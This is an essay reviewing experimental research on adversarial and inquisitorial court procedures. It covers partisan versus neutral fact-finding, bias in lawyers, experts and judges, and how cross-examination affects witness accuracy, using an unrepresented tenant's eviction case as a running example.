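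Suppose that only the landlord has a lawyer, an official investigates for the court, and the evidence is evenly balanced. On these figures, 60% of the facts the judge heard would favour the landlord and 40% the tenant. This bias is much smaller than if the judge heard only from the landlord's lawyer, who would leave out nearly everything that helped the tenant. Lind and colleagues did not test an unopposed partisan, but this follows from how little unfavourable evidence their partisans disclosed. A neutral investigator would therefore remove most of the imbalance but not all of it, because the judge would still hear the lawyer's selected facts in addition to the investigator's balanced ones. A judge who knows which facts came from the lawyer could allow for some of the remaining bias.

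A serious weakness of this comparison is that the neutrals differed from the partisans in their instructions and pay but were presumably just as able, whereas a poor advocate in a real case wants to win but doesn't know how. Buying facts from an experimenter also takes none of the skill needed to recognise a useful document or get a witness to talk. Each condition had only eight or ten students, and some had no real opponent, so the researchers matched them into pairs afterwards. The students played their parts for only one session, but this matters less, since Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found that law students overestimated their side's chances within 40 minutes of getting a role.

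### Finding a fact that one party wants to hide

The students in Lind and colleagues' experiment could buy any fact they could afford. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Michael Block and colleagues instead gave one party a damaging fact and tested which procedure revealed it. A referee decided between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who did not. In the adversarial version, the two parties developed and presented the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the result. This design meets Damaska's main objection to the 1972 experiment, because the inquisitorial referee actually investigates.

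The better procedure depended on what Mr. Right knew. When only Mr. Wrong had the damaging information, the inquisitorial referee exposed it more often and decided more accurately. When Mr. Right had a clue about what his opponent was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

The likely explanation is that a clue helps only if the person who has it can use it. Without a clue, Mr. Right badly wants to expose Mr. Wrong but doesn't know what to ask, and Mr. Wrong can present his case in a way that avoids its weak point. The referee has no clue either, but can question Mr. Wrong on topics he would never have raised. Once Mr. Right has a clue, he can ask about the weak point directly if the procedure lets him ask questions. If he is only a witness, he must rely on the referee to ask him about it.

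The tenant has a clue, since she knows that she told the caretaker about the boiler twice. But she does not know that the landlord's knowledge is a legal issue or that she can demand the repair log, so she cannot follow up the clue as a lawyer would. She may be no better off than a Mr. Right who knows nothing, even though a simple reading of the experiment suggests that she should prefer the adversarial court. A judge who began by asking each party what the other might be hiding could use what she knows without relying on her skill.

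Sometimes the damaging fact never came out under either procedure. Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, went back to those cases to test two predictions from the formal models. Shin's model implies that adversarial judges should do better in such cases when one party is better informed, because they can draw conclusions from a party's silence, but the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Dewatripont and Tirole's work suggested that adversarial deciders would favour compromise, and the adversarial referees were indeed more likely to split the disputed sum equally.

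Splitting the sum is a cautious response to two conflicting stories, but the deserving party loses half of what they are owed. The referees may not have reasoned about silence as Shin's arbitrator does, and a busy judge might not either. The comparison needs some care, however, because the two procedures revealed hidden facts at different rates, so the cases left unresolved under one may have been harder than those under the other.

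### Rival experts and an honest check

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, tested whether people can learn from two opponents when one wants to mislead them. They had 324 students answer two-choice maths questions from a college entrance test. The students had a minute for each question, and won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. In most groups, the researchers picked two participants as "experts" and showed them the right answer, while the rest acted as jurors. One expert earned money for every juror who answered correctly, and the other for every juror who answered wrongly. The jurors knew this but did not know which expert was which.

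In theory the jurors should have ignored both experts, but they seem to have trusted them when the two agreed. This worked well because both experts lied about the same question only twice. When both told the truth, jurors were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. Leaving those occasions aside, competition alone raised the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 14 points, though the margin of error just included zero.

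Other conditions helped more. The table compares jurors who heard from two experts under various rules with jurors who worked alone.

| Rule for the experts | Increase in the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| $15 penalty for lying | 56 points |
| $1 penalty for lying | 51 points |
| Experimenter always corrects false statements | 54 points |
| Experimenter corrects them half the time | 23 points |
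| As above, with a $1 penalty if caught | 46 points |
| Experts exchange reasons at no cost | 44 points |

The last result is the most encouraging for adversarial procedure. When the experts had to give reasons, the one who gained from the jurors' mistakes always lied and the other always told the truth, yet the jurors did much better than when they heard only answers. Presumably, jurors who could follow a little algebra could tell whose reasons were correct. This might not carry over to a dispute about what a caretaker knew in December, because nobody can check those arguments with arithmetic.

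Boudreau and McCubbins compare the experimenter's corrections to cross-examination. The corrections seem closer to the work of an infallible neutral investigator, since the experimenter knew the answer and quietly replaced any lie with the truth. A cross-examining lawyer can only try to persuade the jury that a witness is wrong. On this reading, adding a reliable neutral check to a contest between partisans greatly improves decisions, and even an occasional check does so if liars who are caught are penalized.

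The paper concludes that reformers need not switch to an inquisitorial system, but the experiment could not test this because it had no inquisitorial condition. It also gave both experts the same knowledge and assigned their roles at random. It therefore shows how jurors cope when one expert wants to mislead them, but not how they would cope if one expert argued much better than the other.

### Spending and settlement

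The economists who designed the head-start contest also had 234 students in Lausanne play it for money in the roles of doctor and patient. The doctor first chose whether to pay for extra care, which cut the risk of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. After an injury, the two could fight over damages of 100 units, and in some rounds they could try to settle first. The side that deserved to win had a head start of 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version.

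In the rounds without settlement, each side spent an average of 53.1 units under the adversarial version and 40.6 under the inquisitorial version. The judge's stronger role reduced spending, as the model predicted, but by less than a quarter, whereas the predicted fall was more than 60%, from 40 units to 15. People tend to overspend once they are in a contest, and they exceeded the prediction most in the inquisitorial version, where the model gave them less reason to spend. Spending was even higher after settlement talks had failed, at 74.6 units in the adversarial version and 50.9 in the inquisitorial, though those pairs may have included the most stubborn negotiators.

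Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version, and careless doctors less often. This is weak evidence that inquisitorial courts are more accurate, because no person acted as judge and, as in the model, the head start always went to the side that deserved to win. The adversarial version was more accurate than the model predicted. Patients who knew their doctor had been careful spent about 13 units less than other patients, so some people with bad cases spent less than they could have.

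Pairs settled 51.0% of the time in the adversarial version and 43.5% in the inquisitorial version. The adversarial trial was more expensive, so pairs had more to gain by avoiding it. Careful doctors, who should have paid nothing, paid an average of 58.1 units to settle in the adversarial version and 37.6 in the inquisitorial version. Careless doctors paid about the same in both, 79.5 and 76.5. Settlements in the inquisitorial version therefore followed the merits more closely. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a more active judge might improve the offer the tenant hears in the corridor, even if her case never reaches the courtroom, as long as she knows how the judge would treat her defence.

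In the rounds without settlement, doctors also took care more often in the inquisitorial version (56.0% of the time) than in the adversarial version (44.6%). This difference was no longer statistically significant when the economists took the cost of care into account, and it was smaller when the players could settle. Each unit spent on litigation gave either player the same influence, so the experiment, like the model, had no unequal advocates.

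### Which procedure people think is fair

A separate group of experiments asked people which procedure they would want. The answers are evidence about perceived fairness rather than accuracy.

LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976), in *Procedure*, recruited 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg, where courts are largely inquisitorial. The students read about an assault case with ten statements favouring one side and four favouring the other. Some played the party with the better evidence, some played the party with the worse, and some did not yet know which they would be. Law students played the person who might decide the case. Half of the participants then said how much they would like to use each of twelve procedures, which ranged from a judge who controlled everything to bargaining without a judge.

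The Chapel Hill students liked the adversarial procedure best. The Hamburg students preferred mediation with representatives, and their least favorite was a procedure in which an active judge works with a single court investigator. Among the procedures in which an outsider decides, both groups ranked the adversarial one first. The Hamburg students had not grown up with it, so familiarity alone cannot explain the preference. LaTour and colleagues attribute the preference to the opportunity the procedure gives the parties to present their evidence.

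In an earlier American study by the same group, people in every role again ranked the adversarial procedure first, but those with the better evidence liked inquisitorial procedures more than those with the worse evidence did. This is consistent with the results when law students collected the facts, since having two partisans improves the position of the side that is behind. In Hamburg, however, students with the worse evidence were more favourable to court investigators than the other students were.

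Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system had delivered depended heavily on who won, whereas their views of the inquisitorial system did not. A losing party may accept a decision more easily after an official's inquiry than after an opponent's performance.

People's views of the two procedures also depend on the type of dispute. Thibaut and Walker had argued that inquisitorial procedure gives priority to truth and adversarial procedure to justice between the parties. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) reports three experiments in which people regarded decisions as more legitimate when the procedure suited the dispute. They favoured adversarial methods for disputes high in "relationality", roughly how far a dispute is about the parties' relationship, and inquisitorial methods for disputes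 low in it. An eviction could be high or low in relationality, depending on whether people think it is about the relationship between landlord and tenant or about a boiler.

The preference studies from Chapel Hill and Hamburg varied the strength of each party's evidence but not the quality of its representative. A student who imagines presenting a case through a representative probably imagines a competent one. People might rank the procedures differently if they knew that the other side had the better lawyer, or that they would have no lawyer at all.

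## Experiments on bias in advocates, experts and investigating judges

A neutral investigator protects a badly represented party only by staying impartial. Psychologists have studied two common ways people lose impartiality without noticing. Role-induced bias is the tendency to believe in whichever side one happens to represent. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and trust evidence that fits a theory one already holds. In the tenant's case, the landlord's lawyer and engineer are prone to role-induced bias, and the judge who investigates the boiler is prone to confirmation bias.

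### Lawyers who come to believe their side

Spamann ran an experiment in class at two leading American law schools and found that law students lean towards their side within 40 minutes. In groups of three, 391 students argued a real insider-trading case before an imaginary Supreme Court. They were randomly assigned to speak for the government, speak for the accused trader or play the judge. Afterwards, each student predicted anonymously which side would win. Half of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, compared with 20% of the trader's lawyers and 40% of the judges. Nobody knew the right prediction, but because the roles were assigned at random, the lawyers on the two sides would have made about the same predictions if they had been unbiased.

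Having more time with the role made little difference. The gap was 29 percentage points among students who learned their role five days ahead and 31 among those who learned it in class without a reminder to be neutral. It was 26 points among students who learned their role in class and were reminded to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but that group was small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the reminder. Spamann adds that a gap of 30 points is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

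Wanting to win does not fully explain the effect. Engel and Glöckner (2013), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, offered people €100 for correctly predicting the outcome of a criminal trial. Those who had played the prosecutor still thought a conviction more likely than those who had played the defence did. The usual explanation is that people faced with conflicting evidence build the most consistent story they can, starting from their assigned role, and then give more weight to the evidence that fits it. If this is right, role-induced bias and confirmation bias involve much the same process, and an official without a side can become biased in the same way by forming an early theory.

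The legal scholar Dan Simon argues in *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) that playing an adversarial role distorts people's motives and emotions as well as their reading of the evidence. In the experiments in *The Adversarial Mindset* (Simon, Ahn and colleagues, 2020), people in opposing roles viewed their own side favourably and assumed that their opponents were biased the other way. Simon and Melnikoff found in *Zeal Spillovers* (2024) that laypeople playing prosecutors carried their bias into decisions on seeking an indictment and into judgments made before plea negotiations. Defenders of adversarial procedure expect opposing partisans to expose each other's bias, but prosecutors decide on their own whether to seek an indictment.

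Something similar happens in an eviction court when the tenant has no lawyer. The landlord's lawyer may sincerely believe that the tenant invented the complaint about the boiler, and nobody equally committed to the tenant's side will contest this. Practising lawyers, who have more experience than students in a classroom, also lean towards their own side when they predict results, although some may have chosen cases they already believed in.

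### Experts hired by one side

Lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, so a difference between the two sides' experts in a real case may reflect only the lawyers' choice of experts. To rule this out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The experts attended a free two-day course on assessing sexual offenders and in return agreed to do paid work for a state agency. When they returned, each met a real lawyer, who led them to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. They all scored the same four offenders on two standard measures of the risk of reoffending.

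Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, though some experts showed no bias. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. According to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, different experts' scores on these tests rarely differ by more than a few points in other settings, yet most opposing pairs in this experiment differed by more than chance would explain.

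This result applies more directly to real courts than most laboratory findings, because the participants were experienced professionals who thought the work was real. The gap may be larger in practice, since lawyers also choose experts who already lean their way. Experts are poor at correcting their own bias. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022), a survey of experiments, reports that mental health experts know about the risk of bias but wrongly believe willpower alone can overcome it.

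The obvious remedy is for the court to appoint the expert. When both parties can afford an expert, the two biases may partly cancel out, although the judge then has to choose between conflicting opinions. When a landlord can afford an engineer and the tenant cannot, nothing offsets the bias of the landlord's engineer, so a court-appointed engineer helps most where the parties are most unequal. However, Murrie and colleagues had no group working for the court, so their experiment shows that experts are biased towards the side that hires them, but not how accurate a court-appointed expert would be. A court-appointed engineer can also make an honest mistake, which a tenant who cannot pay for a second opinion may never discover.

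A court-appointed expert can be influenced by the court's own theory of the case. Crime scene investigators may interpret the same scene differently depending on what they have heard beforehand. If a judge wants an independent opinion on a boiler, for example, the engineer should examine it before reading the case file.

### Judges who have read the file

In a German criminal case, the judge who reads the investigation file and decides whether a conviction is likely enough to justify a trial may also preside over that trial. The legal scholar Bernd Schünemann suspected that this makes judges less open to evidence for the defence. *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes* (Barton, 1993), an article for defence lawyers on when to introduce evidence, describes three experiments from his research programme in Mannheim.

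In one experiment, 45 participants read either an incriminating file or an ambiguous one and decided whether to open the trial. All then read the same ambiguous trial record. Those who had read the incriminating file convicted more often and were more confident in their decisions. Letting the file influence the verdict may be rational, because the file contains information, but German law requires the verdict to rest on what the court hears at trial.

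The results of another experiment are harder to explain as sensible use of the investigation file. Researchers gave 35 judges and prosecutors a long trial record on a computer. Some had received the whole investigation file a few days earlier. Near the end of the record, a defence witness appeared whom the file had given no reason to expect. Participants who had read the file convicted significantly more often. They also remembered this witness's testimony less well and attributed statements to him that he had never made.

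In the remaining experiment, all 34 trainee lawyers read the file and a trial record. For some, the record ended with a surprise defence witness who accused the prosecution's witnesses of lying as part of a plot. Of those who read his testimony, 80% convicted, compared with 68% of those who did not. If the groups were equal in size, this difference amounts to about two people, so it is weak evidence that a late witness harms the defence. However, those who read his testimony also rated the main prosecution witnesses as significantly more credible.

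Barton thinks the effect depends on ambiguous evidence, which the researchers created by using prison inmates as witnesses. He doubts it would be as strong against reliable forensic evidence or in sentencing decisions. The effect also applies directly only to judges who have read the file, who are usually a minority on panels of professional and lay judges.

Later work with larger samples suggests a smaller effect. In one experiment, 143 German judges and prosecutors read about a father suspected of severely injuring his child. Some then read that a witness had recognised the father's voice, and others read that the voice had sounded much too young to be his. The witness had heard the voice under the same conditions in both versions, but participants rated those conditions as poorer when the statement favoured the father. This difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the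 ratings, and the two groups did not reliably differ in how trustworthy they found the witness. The participants had made no earlier decision that they might want to defend.

Ordering a defendant's detention before trial seems to affect how a judge later assesses guilt. Moa Lidén, Minna Gräns and Peter Juslin of Uppsala University gave 64 Swedish judges eight criminal cases. In some, the judges decided for themselves whether to detain the defendant. In others, they learned what a colleague had decided. They considered detained defendants less trustworthy overall. When they had ordered the detention themselves, they also rated the evidence of guilt as stronger and convicted more often than when a colleague had ordered it. Part of this difference may arise because a judge who chooses detention has probably already found the evidence strong, whereas a judge who learns of a colleague's order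 may disagree with it. Still, the participants were practising judges making decisions much like those in their ordinary work, although on paper and without a defendant present.

Irrelevant details can also influence an early theory of a case. *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding* (2020) reports an experiment in which 105 Dutch criminal judges read versions of a case file that differed in details with no bearing on guilt. The details affected how strongly the judges believed the suspect was guilty, and this belief affected which further inquiries they preferred.

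### Investigators with a duty to both sides

Unlike judges who read a file, investigators have to form their own theory of the case. In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, the same Uppsala researchers found that 60 Swedish police officers preparing to question a suspect wrote more questions that presumed guilt when the suspect was under arrest. Their 2019 paper *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* found that Swedish prosecutors, by contrast, assessed the evidence in a fairly balanced way until they pressed charges, and only then leaned towards guilt. Students given the same task leaned towards guilt throughout, so experiments on students may exaggerate the bias of professionals.

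Two experiments compared neutral investigators with partisan ones. In one, reported in O'Sullivan's *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity* (2008), Dan Simon and two colleagues asked 300 people to investigate whether a student had cheated. Some worked for the prosecution, some for the defence, and some for the judge and both parties. All were told to be fair, but those working for the prosecution were considerably more likely to think the student guilty than those working for the defence. The neutral investigators fell in between.

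The other experiment looked at a reform Switzerland made in 2011, when it abolished its examining judges, who investigated crimes before trial, and gave their work to prosecutors. In *Role-induced bias in criminal prosecutions*, Egli Anthonioz, Schweizer and colleagues (2018) asked 284 Swiss students to imagine themselves in one of three roles. Two of these, the examining judge and the prosecutor, had the same duty to look for incriminating and exonerating evidence with equal care, but the prosecutor would later argue for a conviction in court. The students read about a man suspected of snatching a handbag, gave a verdict, chose three further inquiries from a list of six and then gave a second verdict.

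| Role | Guilty verdicts at first | Guilty verdicts at the end | Share of chosen inquiries likely to incriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer | 39% | 25% | 38% |
| Examining judge | 43% | 34% | 41% |
| Prosecutor | 50% | 42% | 45% |

The results follow the expected order, but the differences are small. Only the final verdicts differed significantly between the roles, and that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for gender, university and the severity of the crime. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the view that an examining judge is fairer than a prosecutor with the same duties. Students who imagined a role for a few minutes may have been less influenced by the role than a career prosecutor would be.

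The students' first impressions had a clearer effect on their investigations. Those who initially thought the suspect innocent chose less incriminating inquiries, whereas their role made no significant difference in the same analysis. An investigating judge who suspects the wrong person early on could therefore run a one-sided investigation even without representing either party. In the French Outreau case, an investigating judge pursued a mistaken theory of a large child-abuse ring, which shows the harm this can do.

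### Remedies for an early theory

When one judge investigates and another conducts the trial, the trial judge has no earlier decision to defend, and the Swedish detention experiment supports this. But the trial judge can still learn the investigating judge's theory from the case file. Participants in the Mannheim experiments had not conducted the investigation themselves, yet reading about it affected their verdicts. Telling judges to disregard parts of the file may not be enough. In experiments with 1,432 Americans, Engel, Golder and Rahal found that measures against bias reduced the influence of an unlawful wiretap on verdicts but did not remove it.

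The German experiments led researchers to favour a mixed form of trial, in which the judge leads the questioning but has not seen the file. This prevents the file from shaping the judge's expectations, but leaves the judge with the ignorance that Frankel warned about. The judge might instead read original documents, such as the landlord's repair log, without the investigator's summary, although none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

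A legal duty to look for evidence of innocence directs some of officials' attention to the other side. In the Swiss experiment, students in both official roles chose more exonerating inquiries than incriminating ones. But so did the defence lawyers, and all the officials had the duty, so the experiment cannot show how much difference it made. A general instruction to be fair did not prevent bias in Simon's experiment, and Spamann's reminder had no detectable effect.

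More specific tasks have worked better. Spamann cites an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which asking participants, who were not lawyers, to write down the weaknesses of their own case removed their bias and the deadlock it caused in negotiations. Engel reports that judges who must write out their reasons before deciding are less biased, whereas those who write them afterwards may only justify a biased decision. Rating each piece of evidence separately helped less. In an experiment with 80 Swedish law students, those who did this rated the overall evidence as weaker than those who gave only an overall rating, but the two groups' verdicts did not reliably differ.

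An investigating judge could therefore have to write out the best case against the current theory before closing the file. Giving this task to a partisan might work better, since Lind and colleagues found that a partisan with a weak case keeps searching when the evidence goes against them. In a criminal investigation, that person could be a defence lawyer with the right to request inquiries. The tenant would need someone to do the same for her before the hearing, because a judge who already sees her as an ordinary non-payer may give too little weight to a repair log that turns up late.

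Giving the investigation to a neutral official partly protects against unequal advocacy. The official has no client to believe in, and in the experiments neutral investigators were less one-sided than partisans. They still formed early theories, however, and a skilled lawyer can influence those theories by giving the official a clear, well-documented account first. When the evidence is ambiguous, Barton advises defence lawyers to do this before the trial begins. A party without a lawyer is less likely to know that the timing matters.

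## Experiments on cross-examination and the accuracy of witnesses

Adversarial courts rely on cross-examination to correct a one-sided account. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", and Supreme Court justices have quoted him ever since. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) also quotes his less famous follow-up warning that a lawyer "may make the truth appear like falsehood".

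Wigmore's claim implies that cross-examination should expose false testimony, whether the witness is lying or mistaken, and test true testimony without damaging it. Questions that make liars change their answers are useful only if truthful witnesses change theirs less often. If both change their answers equally often, the court cannot use a changed answer to distinguish them, and the party with the better cross-examiner can discredit witnesses whether or not they are truthful.

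### How questions change answers

Manuals for trial lawyers recommend closed, leading questions, because an open question lets the witness add something damaging. A leading question suggests its own answer ("You never told the caretaker, did you?"), so a witness who disagrees has to contradict the lawyer. A compound question joins several claims, and a witness who agrees with one may seem to accept them all. Repeating a question can imply that the first answer was wrong.

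Witnesses don't always notice that a question has confused them. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, describes an experiment in which children answered questions about a video. With simple questions, over 90% of the children could tell whether they had understood. When they thought they had understood a question in lawyers' language, only 54% were right.

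In transcripts of sexual abuse trials, 75% of children aged 5 to 13 changed at least part of their testimony under cross-examination, and some withdrew the allegation. Adults in sexual offence trials made just as many changes. But nobody can tell from a transcript whether a change made the testimony more accurate, so researchers have tested witnesses on staged events.

### Honest witnesses under pressure

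In 2003 Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer let the children describe the visit freely and then asked four yes-or-no questions. After another eight months, the children watched a recording of that interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, if a child had said she tried on handcuffs, the interviewer asked confusing questions about them and then suggested that somebody had told her to say it.

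Under this questioning, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They changed correct answers as readily as wrong ones and ended up no more accurate than if they had guessed, including the many children who had started with four correct answers. In a repeat of the experiment, 9- and 10-year-olds were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

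Fading memory does not explain these results, since other children did just as badly when the cross-examination came one to three days after the first interview. Repeated questioning does not explain them either. When O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original simple questions a second time, the children's accuracy fell, but cross-examination lowered accuracy several times as much. The interviewers in these experiments were friendlier than many lawyers, though they challenged every answer. A real lawyer attacks only the answers that hurt the client, which may well be the true ones.

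Adults also change their answers under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a film of a crime. A trainee barrister cross-examined the students about four weeks after they had given their accounts. The barrister knew which four points would help an imaginary client if the witness changed them. Of the students, 73% changed at least one of the four and 14% changed three. They altered both correct and incorrect answers, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had so few witnesses and only one barrister, but Zajac and colleagues count three studies out of four in which this style of questioning made adults less accurate.

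Later work with larger groups suggests that the form of the question matters. In an online experiment, 151 people watched a mock theft, answered 20 questions about it and, a few days later, answered a second set, most of them in the style of cross-examination. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their correct ones. Because about 77% of the first answers had been correct, roughly 25 of every 100 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right.

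Negatives and double negatives ("Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?") reduced accuracy in that experiment, but leading questions did not. In a follow-up with 352 people, leading questions that suggested a wrong answer produced more accurate answers than simple questions did, perhaps because they made people suspicious. But it's easier to be suspicious of a question on a screen than of a barrister. When 60 adults in England and Wales faced a live cross-examination about a hit-and-run, the most directive leading questions reduced their accuracy most.

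### Liars and mistaken witnesses

Since most of these witnesses were trying to tell the truth, the experiments do not show whether cross-examination catches liars. Greathouse (2009), in *Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?*, tested this with 106 students. Each student went on a scavenger hunt with a partner, secretly an actor, who either stole a wallet or did not. The students then testified about the partner in a mock courtroom, some truthfully and others lying as instructed.

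Some witnesses faced no cross-examination. Others faced traditional cross-examination, in which the lawyer began with the most damaging evidence, camera footage of the witness and their partner standing beside the wallet. With the rest, the lawyer used a technique from research on police interviews and withheld the footage until the witness had said where everyone stood. Liars found this more uncomfortable, and only 15% of them had an explanation for the footage, compared with 36% of liars who had heard about it at the start.

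Greathouse edited each testimony into a short trial and showed the trials to 419 people eligible for jury service. Their honesty ratings did not reliably differ between liars and truth-tellers, whichever kind of cross-examination they had watched, if any. Longer questioning by an experienced lawyer might have revealed more, but the result does not support the belief that jurors can detect a lie once a lawyer has cross-examined the witness.

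Saykaly (2015), in *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports*, tested questions that were hard but not leading, such as asking children aged 9 to 12 to recount events in reverse order. Adults who watched judged the children's truthfulness correctly 49.4% of the time before this questioning and 52.3% after it, both close to chance, though they got better at recognising false reports.

The most favourable evidence for Wigmore concerns witnesses who are honestly mistaken. In a 1979 experiment that Greathouse summarises, people who had seen a staged theft identified either the culprit or the wrong person. When they were cross-examined with leading questions, jurors believed 84% of the accurate witnesses and 73% of the mistaken ones. Without leading questions, jurors believed the mistaken witnesses more often, at 86% compared with 76% of the accurate ones. However, research assistants asked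 the questions in that experiment. In a later experiment with real lawyers, jurors' ratings of the defendant's guilt were no different for accurate and mistaken witnesses. The lawyers' experience made no reliable difference either. This is a rare hint that skill in questioning may matter less than lawyers suppose, though years of practice are only a rough measure of skill.

Jurors can sometimes tell when a witness has been questioned badly. In a mock abuse trial that Zajac and colleagues describe, the conviction rate fell when a child withdrew her allegation after suitable questions, but did not fall significantly when the questions were unsuitable. Jurors seem to find it harder to judge technical evidence. *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that cross-examining an expert about the scientific quality of an intelligence test did not help 192 mock jurors evaluate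 it. A tenant's lawyer who exposed the weak points in a landlord's engineering report might likewise fail to help jurors evaluate the report.

### Why re-examination matters

After a cross-examination, the lawyer who called the witness can usually question the witness again to repair the damage. Fluet and Lanzi show why this re-examination is important. In their model, a plaintiff who has to prove the case may find one favourable document, and sometimes a second one that settles the matter. If the second document is damaging, the plaintiff shows the court only the first. A defendant who has found the damaging document can produce it. Otherwise, the defendant's lawyer can question the plaintiff to suggest that something is missing.

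The lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail this questioning. Harsher questions make more of them fail, but they also catch more honest ones, so a sensible court draws a weaker conclusion from each failure. The lawyer does best by being just harsh enough that a failure leaves the court thinking both sides equally likely to be right, because a plaintiff with the burden of proof then loses. The rulings reversed this way create as many mistakes as they correct, so accuracy would stay the same if nothing else changed. But both parties now search less, because evidence is less useful to a plaintiff when questioning may discredit it, and the defendant can rely on questions instead of looking for documents.

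The table shows an example in which each party is equally likely to be in the right and the second document exists half the time. Fluet and Lanzi give the figures for failed questioning and successful searches in the first two rows, and the rest follow from the model's equations.

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Correct decisions |
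|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | – | – | 86% | 50% | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44% | 85% | 79% | 31% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 5% | 54% | 84% | 41% | 77.4% |

Cross-examination alone catches most of the plaintiffs who hid something. But honest plaintiffs far outnumber dishonest ones, so about seven in ten of those who fail have hidden nothing. The re-examiner rescues nearly all the honest plaintiffs, along with some dishonest ones, by asking the question that the cross-examiner avoided. Both parties still search less than they would without cross-examination, so the overall gain in this example is small, and with other numbers it could be a loss.

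The model assumes that both examiners are equally able. In an eviction hearing, the landlord's lawyer can cross-examine a tenant who has no lawyer, but nobody will re-examine her, so she falls in the worst row of the table. Fluet and Lanzi treat questioning by the court as a substitute for re-examination, so a judge who asked her to explain her answer could repair much of the damage from cross-examination.

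Research on children suggests that this kind of damage is reversible. When a different interviewer asked cross-examined children the original simple questions a week later, their accuracy returned to its earlier level. However, unlike a trial lawyer, that interviewer had been with the children at the event. Zajac and colleagues also note that lawyers in real trials sometimes don't re-examine even a child who has taken back an allegation.

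### The interview before the hearing

A lawyer can also influence a witness before the hearing. *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (Sheppard and Vidmar, 1980) reports two experiments in which about fifty students each watched a film of a fight. A different student, playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, then interviewed each witness, who testified a week after seeing the fight. Witnesses who had met a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. People who knew nothing about the fight then heard the testimony, and the slant affected what they believed had happened and whom they held responsible.

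The lawyer's personality made a large difference. Partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often elicited testimony that hurt their own client. This is some of the most direct evidence that an advocate's skill or ruthlessness can change what witnesses say. The landlord's caretaker, who remembered a complaint about draughts after an hour with the lawyer, may be sincere. If so, a tenant who cross-examines him for signs of lying will find none. Sheppard and Vidmar thought trained lawyers would have more influence than their students did, but conceded that real courts may have safeguards the experiments lacked.

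### Other ways to question a witness

A judge who questions the witness first, as in an inquisitorial court, can use the simple, open questions that produce the most accurate answers. But none of these experiments compared a judge's questions with a cross-examiner's, and a judge who forms a theory of the case early may also ask leading questions. Judges in adversarial courts can already stop unsuitable questions but rarely do, possibly because they fear looking biased. In one survey, over 87% of judges said they made sure that children could understand the questions, yet in 26 New Zealand transcripts nobody intervened when a child was asked an inappropriate question.

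England and Wales have kept cross-examination by lawyers but changed how it is done for children and other vulnerable witnesses. A communication specialist, called an intermediary, assesses the witness and advises the court on how to phrase questions. At a ground-rules hearing before the witness testifies, the judge and lawyers settle matters such as how long the questioning will last and which topics and wording to avoid. The lawyers may also cross-examine the witness on video before the trial, and the jury watches the recording.

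Intermediaries have the clearest measured benefit. When barristers put seven false suggestions to children aged 6 to 11, 94% of the children agreed with at least one, but those with an intermediary's help agreed significantly less often. The effect of ground-rules hearings is harder to isolate because these hearings usually accompany the use of an intermediary. Recording cross-examination early should help witnesses whose memories are fading, and longer delays reduced children's accuracy in two of the three experiments that varied the delay. But children also did badly within days of the first interview, so recording the same confusing questions earlier would fix only part of the problem.

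Preparing the witness is another option. Children who spent about twenty minutes practising answering difficult questions on an unrelated topic later changed fewer of their correct answers under cross-examination, though the benefit faded with time. Warning children without giving them practice did not seem to be enough.

Defence lawyers object that these measures weaken a test the accused may badly need. In many abuse cases the only evidence is the complainant's word, and an innocent defendant has little to rely on except questions that might show it to be false. Zajac and colleagues accept that leaving such testimony untested is dangerous. They add that nearly all the children in their experiments began with accurate accounts, so the results cannot show how an intermediary would affect the testimony of a child whose story was invented. The experiment with the barristers has the same limitation,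 because every suggestion was false and resisting it was always right.

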